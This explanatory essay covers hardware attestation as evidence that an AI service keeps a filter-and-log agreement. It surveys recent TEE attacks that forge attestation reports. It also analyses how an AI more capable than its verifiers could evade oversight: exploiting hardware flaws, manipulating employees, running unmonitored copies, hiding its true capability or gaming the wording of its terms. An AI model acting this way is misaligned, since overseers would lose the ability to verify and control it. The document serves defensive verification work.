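Some attacks on a TEE leave its reports accurate. Side-channel attacks, for example, extract protected information through unintended physical or timing effects. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a 2026 side-channel attack called TDXRay. Researchers reconstructed users' prompts word for word from an Intel TDX virtual machine by observing which parts of the processor's cache the language model used while it split the text into word parts. The measurement in that machine's report was still correct. Such a leak would break a promise to keep the client's questions secret, but not the promise to filter and log every message.

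A leak is much more serious if it exposes the attestation key, which would let the host forge reports, or the program's message-signing key, which would let the host sign unfiltered messages elsewhere.

An attacker can also take over a program after the hardware has measured it. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes such an attack, developed by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany. The host interferes with a running AMD confidential virtual machine and gains control of the code inside it without reading its memory in plain text. The researchers recovered a private key from a single faulty signature, got past password prompts, and ran their own code in the virtual machine's kernel. The company in the agreement could use such an attack to make the program skip the filter without changing the launch measurement.

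AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and released processor updates in July and October 2025. The attacker has to run a program on the same processor core as the victim, so a host can also protect its guests by turning off hyperthreading, the feature that lets one core run two programs at once. AMD's attestation reports show whether hyperthreading is on, so the firm can require it to be off.

### Six attacks from 2024 to 2026

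The table lists the best-known attacks that let an attacker forge a report. "Host control" means the attacker runs the software and firmware outside the TEE, as the company does. DDR4 is an older type of server memory, and DDR5 is the current one.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Products affected | Could reports be forged? | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Physical, to alter a memory module | Inexpensive | Mainly AMD SEV-SNP | Yes, on SEV-SNP | Software fixes from Intel and AMD |
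| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief physical access and host control | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Yes | Intel: beyond what its memory encryption protects against |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Yes, with a stolen key | Same as for Battering RAM |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Yes, with a stolen key | AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
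| Fabricked (2026) | Host control only | None | AMD SEV-SNP | Yes, in every attempt | AMD released patches in late 2025 |
| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical access and host control | $159 in parts | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Yes, on TDX | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |

BadRAM relied on memory modules that sent the processor false data about themselves. Both vendors were affected, but heise online's *BadRAM* notes that attackers could do more on AMD's processors. After the vendors issued fixes, some of the same researchers built Battering RAM, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven, their university in Belgium, describes it as evidence that the underlying hardware was still vulnerable. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, the board made the secure processor on AMD machines attest that a virtual machine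 with a backdoor was genuine.

According to Intel's notice on the later attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to one generation of Xeon server processors with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extends WireTap to newer generations with DDR5. Earlier estimates had put the cost of equipment for observing memory traffic at around $170,000, but *TEE.fail* used equipment costing under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. The attack also affects AI services on NVIDIA's graphics processors, because NVIDIA's protection depends on a genuine confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Somebody who can forge the main processor's report can pair the forgery with a genuine report from a graphics processor.

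The most lasting damage is to an older AMD generation that the table omits. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes using software alone to extract the secret behind AMD's version-specific signing keys from EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Whoever has the secret can sign as any firmware version, including unreleased ones. Installing the latest firmware does not help, because a host can put the old firmware back, extract the secret, and then sign as the newest version. The secret is fixed in the chip, so AMD cannot replace it with an update. The firm should reject all reports from this generation, whatever firmware version they list.

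### Why old memory passes as new

Several of these attacks exploit the same design choice. Server processors encrypt the data they write to memory but don't check that a later read returns the latest value written. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) calls this missing guarantee freshness.

Suppose the AI service is allowed to send 500 messages a day, and the count in memory is 499. The program sends a message and writes 500, but an attacker stops the write from reaching the memory chip. The program next reads the count as 499, which decrypts correctly, so it sends another message. This is a state rollback of a single value while the program is running. A monotonic counter that the program consults only after a restart would not catch it.

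Processors can check freshness, but doing so for all of a server's memory takes a lot of extra work. A common method gives each small block of memory a version number and protects these numbers with a tree of hashes, whose top value stays inside the processor. Early SGX hardware did something similar for a small protected region. With 64-byte blocks and eight branches at each step, a tree for 128 megabytes has seven levels, and one for a terabyte has twelve. In the worst case, the processor must check every level on each memory read. The vendors left out freshness checks so that protected programs could use the large memories that cloud customers need.

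In the DDRop attack, De Meulemeester and colleagues used dropped memory writes to take control of an Intel TDX machine. They interfered with the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine may use, which let their own virtual machine reach any address in the server. That virtual machine replaced its launch measurement with a trusted program's, and the TDX module returned a valid report containing the false value. They could also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50 percent chance of success at each attempt. The host could then copy the victim's memory in plain text and restore the original setting, leaving its attestation status unchanged. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD SEV-SNP was more limited and that no simple software patch can fix the problem.

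WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a different simplification in the same encryption, which always turns the same value at the same address into the same encrypted data. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore learn to recognize values and eventually work out a key. In its notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel acknowledges that this encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection if they alter or replay data.

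Some machines have optional settings that help.

| Setting | What it limits | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic integrity, on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 | Battering RAM, and DDRop against somebody else's virtual machine | Use DDRop to forge the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine |
| Ciphertext hiding, on newer AMD processors | Host software that reads a guest's encrypted memory | Use TEE.fail, which observes the memory traffic directly |
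| Hyperthreading off, on AMD processors | StackWarp | Use the attacks in the earlier table that affect AMD processors |

Cryptographic integrity is an improvement for a cloud customer who distrusts the host, but it does much less for the client in the example. The company owns both the server and the virtual machine that runs the AI service, and the setting does not prevent it from forging the measurement of its own virtual machine.

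### Forgery by software alone

Fabricked is grouped with the physical attacks, but it is more worrying because the attacker never has to touch the machine. A modern server processor consists of several smaller chips that exchange data over an interconnect. AMD's secure processor, which signs the reports, also sets up the table that protects guests' memory, and its writes travel over the interconnect. But AMD lets the host's firmware configure part of the routing. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde showed in *FABRICKED* that a malicious host can misdirect these writes, so the secure processor finishes its setup without the protections in place.

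They then started an altered virtual machine and obtained a report with the original's measurement, which worked every time. They also switched on debug mode in a running virtual machine. Over about a thousand trials, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and less than two milliseconds. The guest could not detect the failed attempts.

The same research group has since published more attacks of this type. XCA, its website on attacks through the interconnect, describes BreakFAST, which also forges reports using only software. A third attack, *Mior* (2026), appeared in September and again lets a malicious host read a guest's memory or forge its reports. An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse* (2025), broke SEV-SNP's guarantees with a single write to the same protection table, on all three processor generations that supported SEV-SNP. The group argues on XCA that the interconnect has too many interdependent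 parts for anyone to test it exhaustively or verify it formally at scale. If that is right, more such flaws probably exist, and AI systems may help people find them sooner.

A flaw in firmware can usually be patched, unlike a missing hardware check. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the lowest version number that a verifier should accept after the fix for Fabricked: 29 on the EPYC 7003 series, 28 on the 8004 and 9004 series, and 5 on the 9005 series. The firm therefore needs a separate minimum for each processor series and has to update these values whenever AMD fixes another flaw.

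The fix also took months. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the flaw on August 3, 2025. AMD released the first server patch on November 26 and published its bulletin on April 14, 2026. A 90-day agreement that began on the day of disclosure would have ended before any patch existed, and more than five months before AMD announced the problem. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers must learn of a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the patch, even though in confidential computing the provider may be the attacker.

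### Whether physical access should count

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel took a similar view of WireTap and Battering RAM and declined to give them entries in the public catalogue of security flaws.

This position is reasonable for many customers. They rent machines in large data centers with guards and cameras, from providers that would lose far more than they gained if caught planting circuit boards in servers. These customers worry more about a hacker who breaks into the host's software or an administrator who works remotely. Freshness checks on all memory would slow down every customer's machine to stop an attack that few of them will face.

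De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. DDRop requires one short visit to install the board, and after that the attacker works entirely through software. The researchers suggest that the installer could be, for example, a dishonest technician, someone who tampers with the machine during delivery, or an official with a legal order.

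The two sides mostly disagree about who the attacker is. Under a treaty that limits what a country may run in its data centers, the inspected party owns the building, employs the guards, and may have years to work on the machines. It also has far stronger reasons to cheat than a cloud provider does. The 90-day agreement raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because the company that made the promise keeps the server. A vendor that excludes physical attacks from its threat model does not offer the guarantee that the verifier needs in either case.

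How a vendor classifies an attack also matters less to the firm than to the vendor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) classifies a flaw in the secure processor as physical and outside AMD's threat model, but AMD released mitigations anyway as an extra precaution. The firm should require the versions with those mitigations too, since the company in the example has unrestricted physical access to the hardware.

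As long as the server stays in the company's building, a valid report is good evidence against mistakes and outside hackers if the firmware is up to date, but it is weak evidence against deliberate cheating by the company.

### Who makes and certifies the keys

Even if nobody attacks the chip, the client depends on whoever created its key. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, on Schneier on Security, explains that a TEE separates the party that runs a chip from the processor vendor that secures it. For SEV-SNP, AMD's root key is at the top of the certificate chain. When a verifier receives a report, it fetches the certificate that matches the chip and its firmware versions from an AMD server.

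Shen and Qin explain that a report from a Milan processor covers three layers of updatable software, each with a version number from 0 to 255. One chip could therefore have 256³, or about 16.8 million, different signing keys, one for each combination of versions. AMD is unlikely to calculate all of them in the factory, so it probably keeps some secret from which its server can derive them on request. If so, anyone who copied AMD's records could sign reports that appear to come from those chips, without physical access to them.

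A dishonest vendor would not need such records. It could create a new key pair, keep the private key on an ordinary computer, and issue a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip. A government with power over the vendor could order it to do this and keep the order secret. The verifier would see an unbroken chain up to the vendor's root key. No such case is publicly known, but examining reports would not uncover one.

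For the 90-day agreement, this risk is small. AMD has little interest in whether some company filters its messages, and discovery would ruin its reputation. For a treaty, the risk could be decisive. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so another country using their reports to inspect American data centers would be relying on firms that the American government can compel. American inspectors would have the same problem with Chinese chips in China.

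AMD also lets cloud providers sign reports with their own key instead of the one unique to each chip. This is convenient for large providers, but the client wants to know exactly which machine answered, so it should require reports signed with the chip's own key.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy for physical attacks is to keep the company away from the hardware. The server could be kept in a data center that neither party owns, behind seals and cameras, with the company allowed only remote access. Vendors do claim to stop attackers who have only that kind of access. The server would also need protection during delivery, when somebody could install a board or swap a memory module. Occasional inspections of an unguarded site would achieve much less, because a technician can install DDRop's board in minutes and may be able to remove it just as quickly.

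The firm also needs to know that a report comes from the guarded server. Intel suggests that owners identify which platform certificates they hold, so that relying parties can judge how well each machine is physically protected. To protect against a dishonest vendor, the client could buy processors at random from ordinary retail stock and record their identities before installation. The vendor would not know in advance which chips to falsify, but this precaution fails if the vendor holds copies of every chip's secret. Guards don't stop software attacks such as Fabricked. A state may also refuse to let foreign guards near servers that hold its secrets.

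Requiring reports from two vendors' machines can help protect against software flaws and dishonest vendors. The company could run the filter on an Intel machine and again on an AMD machine, and the client would accept a message only with valid signatures from both. The AI model would have to run only once, so the extra cost would be modest. Suppose a cheating company has a 10 percent chance of forging a report on each machine. If the chances are independent, its chance of forging both is 1 percent, and by the earlier formula the client's remaining doubt falls from 2.4 percent to about 0.25 percent. But if everybody who can forge one report can also forge the other, the second machine adds no protection. Fabricked affects only AMD, so requiring a second vendor's report would have stopped it. TEE.fail and DDRop exploit weaknesses that Intel and AMD share, and a company that keeps both servers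 in the same room could attack both. A second vendor is therefore most useful when the site is also guarded.

Open hardware designs would let outsiders look for flaws before a chip goes into service. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's processors too, but found this infeasible because Intel's method for checking the interconnect is proprietary and undocumented. They could study AMD's processors because AMD has published documentation and some source code. AMD's longer list of known software attacks is therefore poor evidence that its chips are weaker.

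Two projects already publish designs for roots of trust. OpenTitan is an open-source security chip, and Caliptra is an open design that manufacturers can build into a larger processor. Anyone can check how these designs store keys and record measurements, but checking that a factory built what the design specifies is much harder. Nobody can hash a physical chip, and examining one in detail under a microscope usually destroys it, so inspectors can only test samples and assume that the rest are the same. An open root of trust also doesn't change the rest of the processor. If the surrounding server lacks memory freshness, an attacker may still be able to tamper with whatever the root of trust has measured. Somebody still has to certify the keys, although a group of rival companies or countries could share that task.

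Gloria Z considers a more drastic design, a chip with a model's weights built permanently into its circuits so that it could not run a different model. She judges it possible in theory but unlikely to meet the industry's needs, because companies replace their models too often.

Another proposal derives each chip's key from tiny manufacturing differences. A circuit called a physical unclonable function turns these differences into a number that is unique to the chip. The number varies a little with temperature and age, so the chip needs stored correction data to recover the same key each time. Nobody has to write a secret into the chip at the factory, and the vendor has no reason to keep a copy. This would address the worry about AMD's records and leave no permanent secret for an attacker to read while the chip is off. But the chip has to reconstruct the key to sign, and malicious code in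 the secure processor might then read it. The vendor could also still certify a key that belongs to no chip, and the method doesn't prevent attacks like Fabricked and DDRop, in which the genuine key signs a false measurement.

Revocation limits the damage from a discovered theft or flaw if it happens quickly, but it often doesn't. After researchers disclosed an attack called ÆPIC Leak in 2022, vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months, according to Unmitigated Risk. Vendors have reason to wait, because revoking a whole product line would cut off honest customers who have no patch yet. The firm has only one service to judge, so it can stop renewing that service's certificates on the day a credible forgery becomes public. Revocation can't help with a theft that nobody has noticed, though, and an attacker who only observes memory traffic may leave no trace.

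For the 90-day agreement, the client should ask for a server in a neutral, guarded data center, with current processors from two vendors for the filter. It should also ask for a clause that ends reliance within a day of any published attack that the firm cannot rule out. If the company insists on keeping the server in its own building, the client should assume the company could forge any report, and should send only work for which it would have accepted the company's word.

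## When the attested AI is more capable than its verifiers

A guarded data center keeps the company away from the server, but the AI still runs on it. Engineers designed TEEs to protect a program from its host. A bank that runs its software in a cloud provider's TEE trusts the software but not the provider. The client in the 90-day agreement may instead trust the company and worry that the AI is looking for a way around the filter.

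Gloria Z describes two kinds of adversary, a commercial operator that wants to cut corners and a state that wants to train AI models covertly and may have power over the chip vendors. An AI that works against its own agreement differs from both because it starts inside the protected area. The TEE may even help it, since encrypting the program's memory stops the host from seeing what the AI is computing there.

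The AI may also influence the host, for example if it writes code for the company's engineers and helps manage the servers. If it can change the server's software, or persuade an engineer to change it, it gains the same control over the host that a dishonest company would have. It could then use attacks like Fabricked, which need only that control, even if the company's managers mean to keep their promise. The client should ask which of the company's systems the AI can change and which employees it talks to. If the AI has little influence there, the company can help the client, because its managers also want to know whether the AI is keeping to the terms.

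For any of this to happen, the AI only has to be better than the security firm at finding flaws or at persuading people, not a superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best human minds in almost every field).

### Where a stronger mind could interfere

| What the AI might affect | Premise at risk | What could happen in the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered hardware flaws | Honest root of trust | The AI finds a flaw that makes forged reports possible |
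| People who run or approve the service | Persistence, no outside copies | An employee does something for the AI that the agreement forbids |
| The update process | Behavior, persistence | The firm approves a new filter with a weakness it didn't notice |
| The design of the verification scheme | Coverage | The firm takes the AI's advice on what to measure, and the advice leaves something out |
| The wording of the terms | None | The AI keeps the promise and still does what the client wanted to prevent |

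People on both sides of the debate about superintelligence agree about the second row. Tegmark and Omohundro, who are optimistic about controlling advanced AI, write that it will probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and conclude that giving a small group too much power makes that group a target. Most of the safeguards in the agreement depend on such a group, because somebody has to approve each update and rollback. Requiring two approvals helps less than it seems to, because an argument that misleads one security engineer may well mislead another.

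An AI that controls the host can evade monitoring without forging an attestation if it can run a second copy of itself. Gloria Z points out that the host can start another confidential virtual machine without the monitoring, and that neither machine can see the other. In her example, a data center with 10,000 graphics processors leaves 1 percent of its capacity unreported. That 1 percent could perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

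The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix with better technology. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for 200 pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener warned that learning machines may be just as literal. Under the agreement, the AI could send a message that the filter's rules allow but that persuades its reader to do something harmful. Even then, the measurement, the proof and the certificates would all be valid, and the company would have kept its promise.

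### The likelihood ratio of a report

For the hardware row, the client can calculate how much a valid report should change its mind. Suppose the agreed code always produces a valid report, and any other code gets one accepted with probability q. Then

odds after the report = odds before the report × 1/q

where the odds compare "the agreed code is running" with "other code is running". The factor 1/q is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a valid report is under the first possibility than under the second. If the client starts with even odds, its belief in the agreed code becomes 1/(1 + q).

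| q | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the agreed code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

The same reasoning applied to the cheating company in the last section. There, the client could get some idea of the probability from published attacks and from how much access the company had. With a more capable AI, the client has to average over very different possibilities. Suppose it is 90 percent confident that q is 0.001 but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the AI can forge reports whenever it likes. If that chance doesn't depend on which code is running, the average is

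0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

and the client's belief is 91 percent. Better hardware that lowers the 0.001 to one in a million leaves the belief at 91 percent, because almost all of the remaining doubt comes from the 10 percent.

An AI that has found a flaw that lets it forge reports can use it every time, so asking for more reports doesn't solve the problem. The 2,160 hourly reports over 90 days may then provide little more evidence than one. More reports would help if each forgery succeeded or failed independently. With a 50 percent chance of success each time, a cheating AI would get through ten checks only about once in a thousand tries.

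### Why q is so hard to estimate

A firm can roughly measure how often human attackers would succeed in forging a report by hiring some to try. If 100 skilled teams try and all of them fail, the rule from software testing (3 divided by the number of tests) puts the success rate of such teams below 3 percent. That result is very weak evidence about how often an AI more skilled than all of them would succeed.

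Reviewers can also estimate how many flaws they have missed. Suppose one team finds ten flaws in the chip's trusted code and a second team, working independently, finds eight, including four that the first team also found. The first team found half of what the second team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. The two teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. But this estimate excludes flaws that teams like these could not recognize, which are the ones that matter most when the AI is more capable than its reviewers.

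Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't sharply predict what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, though the novice can be sure that it won't reach out and knock the pieces over.

A companion article, *Strong uncontainability*, covers agents that use facts people don't know. Someone from the tenth century would not expect an air conditioner to cool a house, even after seeing the exact blueprint, because it depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that he has never heard of. Similarly, the firm might look at the flaw the AI is using and not recognize it as a flaw.

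The article asks how confident people can reasonably be that they have contained an AI inside a computer with no rich channels to the outside, and whether the highest reasonable probability is "more like 20% or 80%". If forging a report were as hard as escaping from such a computer, q would be between 0.2 and 0.8, and the client's belief after a valid report would be between 83 percent (at q = 0.2) and 56 percent (at q = 0.8). That range may be wrong for attestation, but nobody has a method for narrowing it.

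Testing the AI's ability directly shows only the minimum it can do. If the AI breaks into a test machine, the firm knows that it can do at least that much. If it fails, it may have been unable to break in, or it may have held back. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behavior to deceive people, even about how intelligent it is.

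### The case that no hardware root will hold

Pessimists argue from experience with security that any trusted computing base has undiscovered flaws, and that an AI more capable than its verifiers will find some of them before people do. On this view, the AI has no reason to report what it finds, so the verifiers remain unaware of those flaws.

Intel TDX shows that a careful review doesn't mean the next one will find nothing. Before the first version was released, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero, reviewed it with Google Cloud and Intel engineers and confirmed ten vulnerabilities (Google Project Zero, 2023). A second review in 2025 found five more in a later version. In August 2026, Google Cloud announced further flaws in TDX firmware that could let a malicious host bypass attestation checks (*Security bulletins*, 2026). Google had already fixed its own servers. These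 counts don't show whether TDX is getting better or worse, because the versions differ and new features bring new code.

Several of Yudkowsky's arguments about advanced AI in general also apply to attestation. He argues that a powerful AI considers options people would not think of, so they cannot list its possible actions and block the bad ones. If people could fully check an AI's plans in a field in advance, the AI would have to be weaker than they are in that field. He also doesn't expect a second AI to be a reliable inspector, since two sufficiently advanced AIs may gain more by cooperating with each other than with the people who set one to watch the other.

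Engineers normally make a system secure by letting it fail, studying the failure and fixing it. In several of the chip attacks in the last section, researchers published the attack and vendors then patched the flaw. Yudkowsky's most important argument is that people won't get a second attempt if the first serious failure involves an AI that can kill everyone. He explicitly does not claim that building a safe superintelligence is impossible. He thinks people could probably do it in six months with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but that they lack the time and the chance to make mistakes.

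That argument is strongest for the most dangerous systems and much weaker for the AI service in the example. If the AI evades the filter for a week and somebody notices, the client loses money or secrets, and everyone can learn from the failure. The pessimists also haven't established how far a stronger mind's advantage goes. Yudkowsky wrote a book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls its central thesis unproven. According to the review, one of three open questions is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

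### The case that some limits bind any mind

Tegmark and Omohundro accept much of the pessimists' argument about ordinary systems. They reason that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it has some safety property, there must be a way to violate that property, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This is correct, but a proof may exist that nobody has found, so a chip that nobody has proved secure may still be secure, although its users can't tell.

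One proposal is to rely on proofs, since no mind can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. It cites a proof checker that covers all of mainstream mathematics in only 300 lines of Python. Several people can read 300 lines in an afternoon, and an AI's persuasiveness doesn't affect whether a proof passes.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find the proofs, which is the hard part. There are 2^n candidates for a proof of n binary symbols, so splitting the problem into two halves makes the search much smaller. A 40-symbol proof has about a trillion candidates, while two 20-symbol proofs have about two million in total.

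Physical limits also apply to any mind. Gloria Z gives the example of a network cable, which can carry only so much data whatever the software does. Suppose the server's only connection to the outside carries one kilobyte a second, enough for a few short messages. Over a 90-day agreement it could carry at most 7.8 gigabytes, so an AI whose weights fill a terabyte could not copy itself out through that cable. The limit would not prevent the AI from persuading somebody, because a persuasive message can be very short.

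Some parts of attestation have stronger mathematical guarantees than others. If the firm generates a 32-byte nonce with a sound source of randomness, no AI, however capable, can guess it with a probability above 1 in 2^256. The signature is less certain, because nobody has proved that forging one is hard. Cryptographers believe it is hard because many capable people have looked for a shortcut and failed, but a more capable AI might find one. A flaw in the chip is still a much more likely problem than a mathematical breakthrough.

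The optimists still have to connect proofs to machines and people. Like Dickson, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof only moves the problem to whether the model of the world matches reality. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims that any specification of an outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete, and prefers limits that hardware enforces physically. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves say the problems still to solve include creating a framework for provably compliant hardware and proving that a device would detect every physically possible form of tampering. One existing defense erases a chip's keys when its sensors detect tampering, but they note that an attacker could trigger it deliberately to shut the system down.

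In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific doubts about formal verification. But he expects the coming decade to be unusual, because people will face much more powerful adversaries and have AI that is much better at mathematics. He may be right about the mathematics, but better proofs would not remove the need to inspect chips or supervise employees.

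The optimists are convincing about the message-sending program, which is small enough to prove correct, but the pessimists are more convincing about the processor it runs on, which has billions of parts and no complete proof, and about the people around it. The client in the agreement has to rely on all three, so proving the program correct does not make up for weaknesses in the other two.

### Defenders with AI

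Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws, as they did in the second review of TDX. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google worked with Intel on TDX 1.5 in the second and third quarters of 2025. Unlike in the first review, the reviewers had a machine that could run TDX, and they built tools on it to test attacks in practice. They used Google's Gemini model to analyze the system and NotebookLM, an AI research assistant, to navigate the specifications.

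Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports five vulnerabilities and another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. The reviewers also read the code by hand and wrote their own bug-finding programs, so the total doesn't measure what the AI contributed. The review does show that AI was already a practical tool for this work in 2025. The reviewers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, so both defenders and attackers can probably find more now than the review suggests.

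Whether AI that can find security flaws favors defenders depends on who has the better AI and who uses it first. Suppose a chip's trusted code has 40 flaws, the defenders' AI finds 36 of them, and the vendor fixes those. If the attested AI has an even chance of finding each of the other four, it will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94 percent. Defenders therefore have to find nearly every flaw, because an attacker may need only one. If defenders can prove that a component has no flaws of a certain kind, even a much better AI won't find one of that kind there.

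The firm could ask the more capable AI itself to look for flaws. Reports of flaws would be useful, because the firm can test them on a spare machine. If the AI reports that it found none, the firm learns very little, since an AI that intended to use a flaw would give the same answer. The firm should therefore not accept the AI's assurance that no flaws remain unless it comes with a proof.

### What computability theory does and does not show

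Some people think mathematics has shown that verifiers cannot establish whether a more capable AI is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They divide containment into two functions: Harm(R, D) determines whether program R will harm people when run on input D, and Control(R, D) lets R run only if it will not. They prove that no algorithm can compute Harm for every program and input, using the same construction as the halting-problem argument for Rice's theorem, with a harmful action in place of the unfiltered message.

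"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" applies computability theory to AI by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any computer program, and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. The paper concludes that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem. This theorem is sound, but it doesn't support the much broader claim in the title.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) notes that, as with Rice's theorem, people can still prove things about particular programs. CSER also questions the assumption about simulation. A person with pencil and paper can follow the steps of any program, but people have reasons for choosing which steps to follow, and engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

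Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They write that formal verification works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, and that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. That may be true of the AI as a whole, but not of a filter around it, which can be simple and restricted however complicated the AI is.

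The theorem also uses an unusually strict definition of containment, under which the control strategy must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. It therefore does not rule out a cautious system that protects people but sometimes blocks harmless actions.

One of their illustrations is now out of date. A busy beaver is the program of a given size, in a very simple programming system, that writes the most symbols before it stops. In 2021, nobody knew whether the best candidate with five internal states was the busy beaver for that size, because about 40 other machines were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof. No algorithm can solve the problem for every size, but this case was solved with enough work.

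The theorem has little bearing on attestation. It applies to simple programs as much as to intelligent ones, and it doesn't cover stolen keys, flawed chips or persuaded employees. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that the error rate could, at best, be arbitrarily small in practice, though never zero. A client that relies on a report needs a low error rate, but q is hard to estimate, so the client can't know what the rate is.

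### When the check has to be made

A hardware root of trust finished before the AI became capable cannot contain a flaw that the AI planted, but it can contain accidental flaws, which the AI can look for as long as the chip is in use. A root of trust built later with the AI's help may have fewer accidental flaws, but the AI may have left a flaw in on purpose or steered the designers away from noticing one.

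Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker". It is best for people to write and study a small checker first, before any AI is capable enough to corrupt it. The chip that runs the checker should also be made before then, because a compromised chip could report that a false proof had passed.

Their plan has a gap at the specification, which states what the proof has to show. They want people to keep control of this step, with AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in most fields) helping to check that nothing is missing. An AI that can influence the specification can supply a valid proof of a statement that leaves out what the client cares about, without corrupting the checker. The firm should therefore write the specification before it uses such an AI, or at least let the AI only add requirements.

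Tegmark and Omohundro hope that an AI will rewrite its learned knowledge as ordinary code, but they suspect that only an AGI-level AI could do this. Some researchers think that would already be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a different AI could do the translation by studying the first one's network.

Gloria Z notes that proposals for verifying AI through hardware often stress how long new chips take to develop, and AI could improve a great deal in that time. Chip designers also already use AI. Freezing an old design only partly avoids this reliance, because the firmware still needs security fixes, and somebody may write them with the help of the AI that the chip is supposed to report on. The frozen part should be as small as possible, and fixes to everything else should come with proofs of correctness where people can state what the fix must do.

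The client also has to judge the AI as it will be at the end of the agreement. Suppose q is 0.001 for the model the company runs on day one, but rises to 0.2 on day 60, when the company switches to a much more capable model. The filter and its measurement haven't changed, and under the rules for updates the service still counts as the same party for the promise to filter and log. But those rules assumed that the model could not bypass the filter, which is less certain with a more capable model. The client should reassess the hardware whenever the company greatly improves the model. Reports the client received before day 60 are still good evidence about those days, because the weaker model could hardly have forged them.

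Before the AI starts work under the 90-day agreement, the firm should finish the terms, the specification, the proof checker and the rules for approving updates, and publish their hashes so that nobody can quietly change them. The people who approve updates should not correspond with the AI or ask it for advice. If they want AI help with a review, they should use an older and weaker model that the company does not control.

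## Writing attestation into an agreement and judging the whole case

Attestation can support the company's promise to filter and log because measured code does both. Most agreements also contain promises to deliver work on time or to act in good faith, and a valid report is no evidence that some of these will be kept. So before signing, the client should identify which promises attestation can support.

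### Which terms attestation can back

| Term | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Acts that measured code blocks | No message leaves the machine unfiltered | Strong, if the measurement covers every way to send a message |
| Records that measured code must keep | Every message has a log entry | Strong if the client confirms each entry before the message leaves, weak if the only log is on the company's disk |
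| Services that somebody must perform | The AI answers within an hour | Weak, because the host can switch the machine off |
| Intentions and good faith | The AI puts the client's interests first | None |

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that could enforce terms like these. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent runs inside an attested program called the Airlock and can act only through the tools listed in the contract. Under the contract's clauses, it may spend at most 2,000 euros, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. With each request to use a tool, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the clauses. A small program checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is correct.

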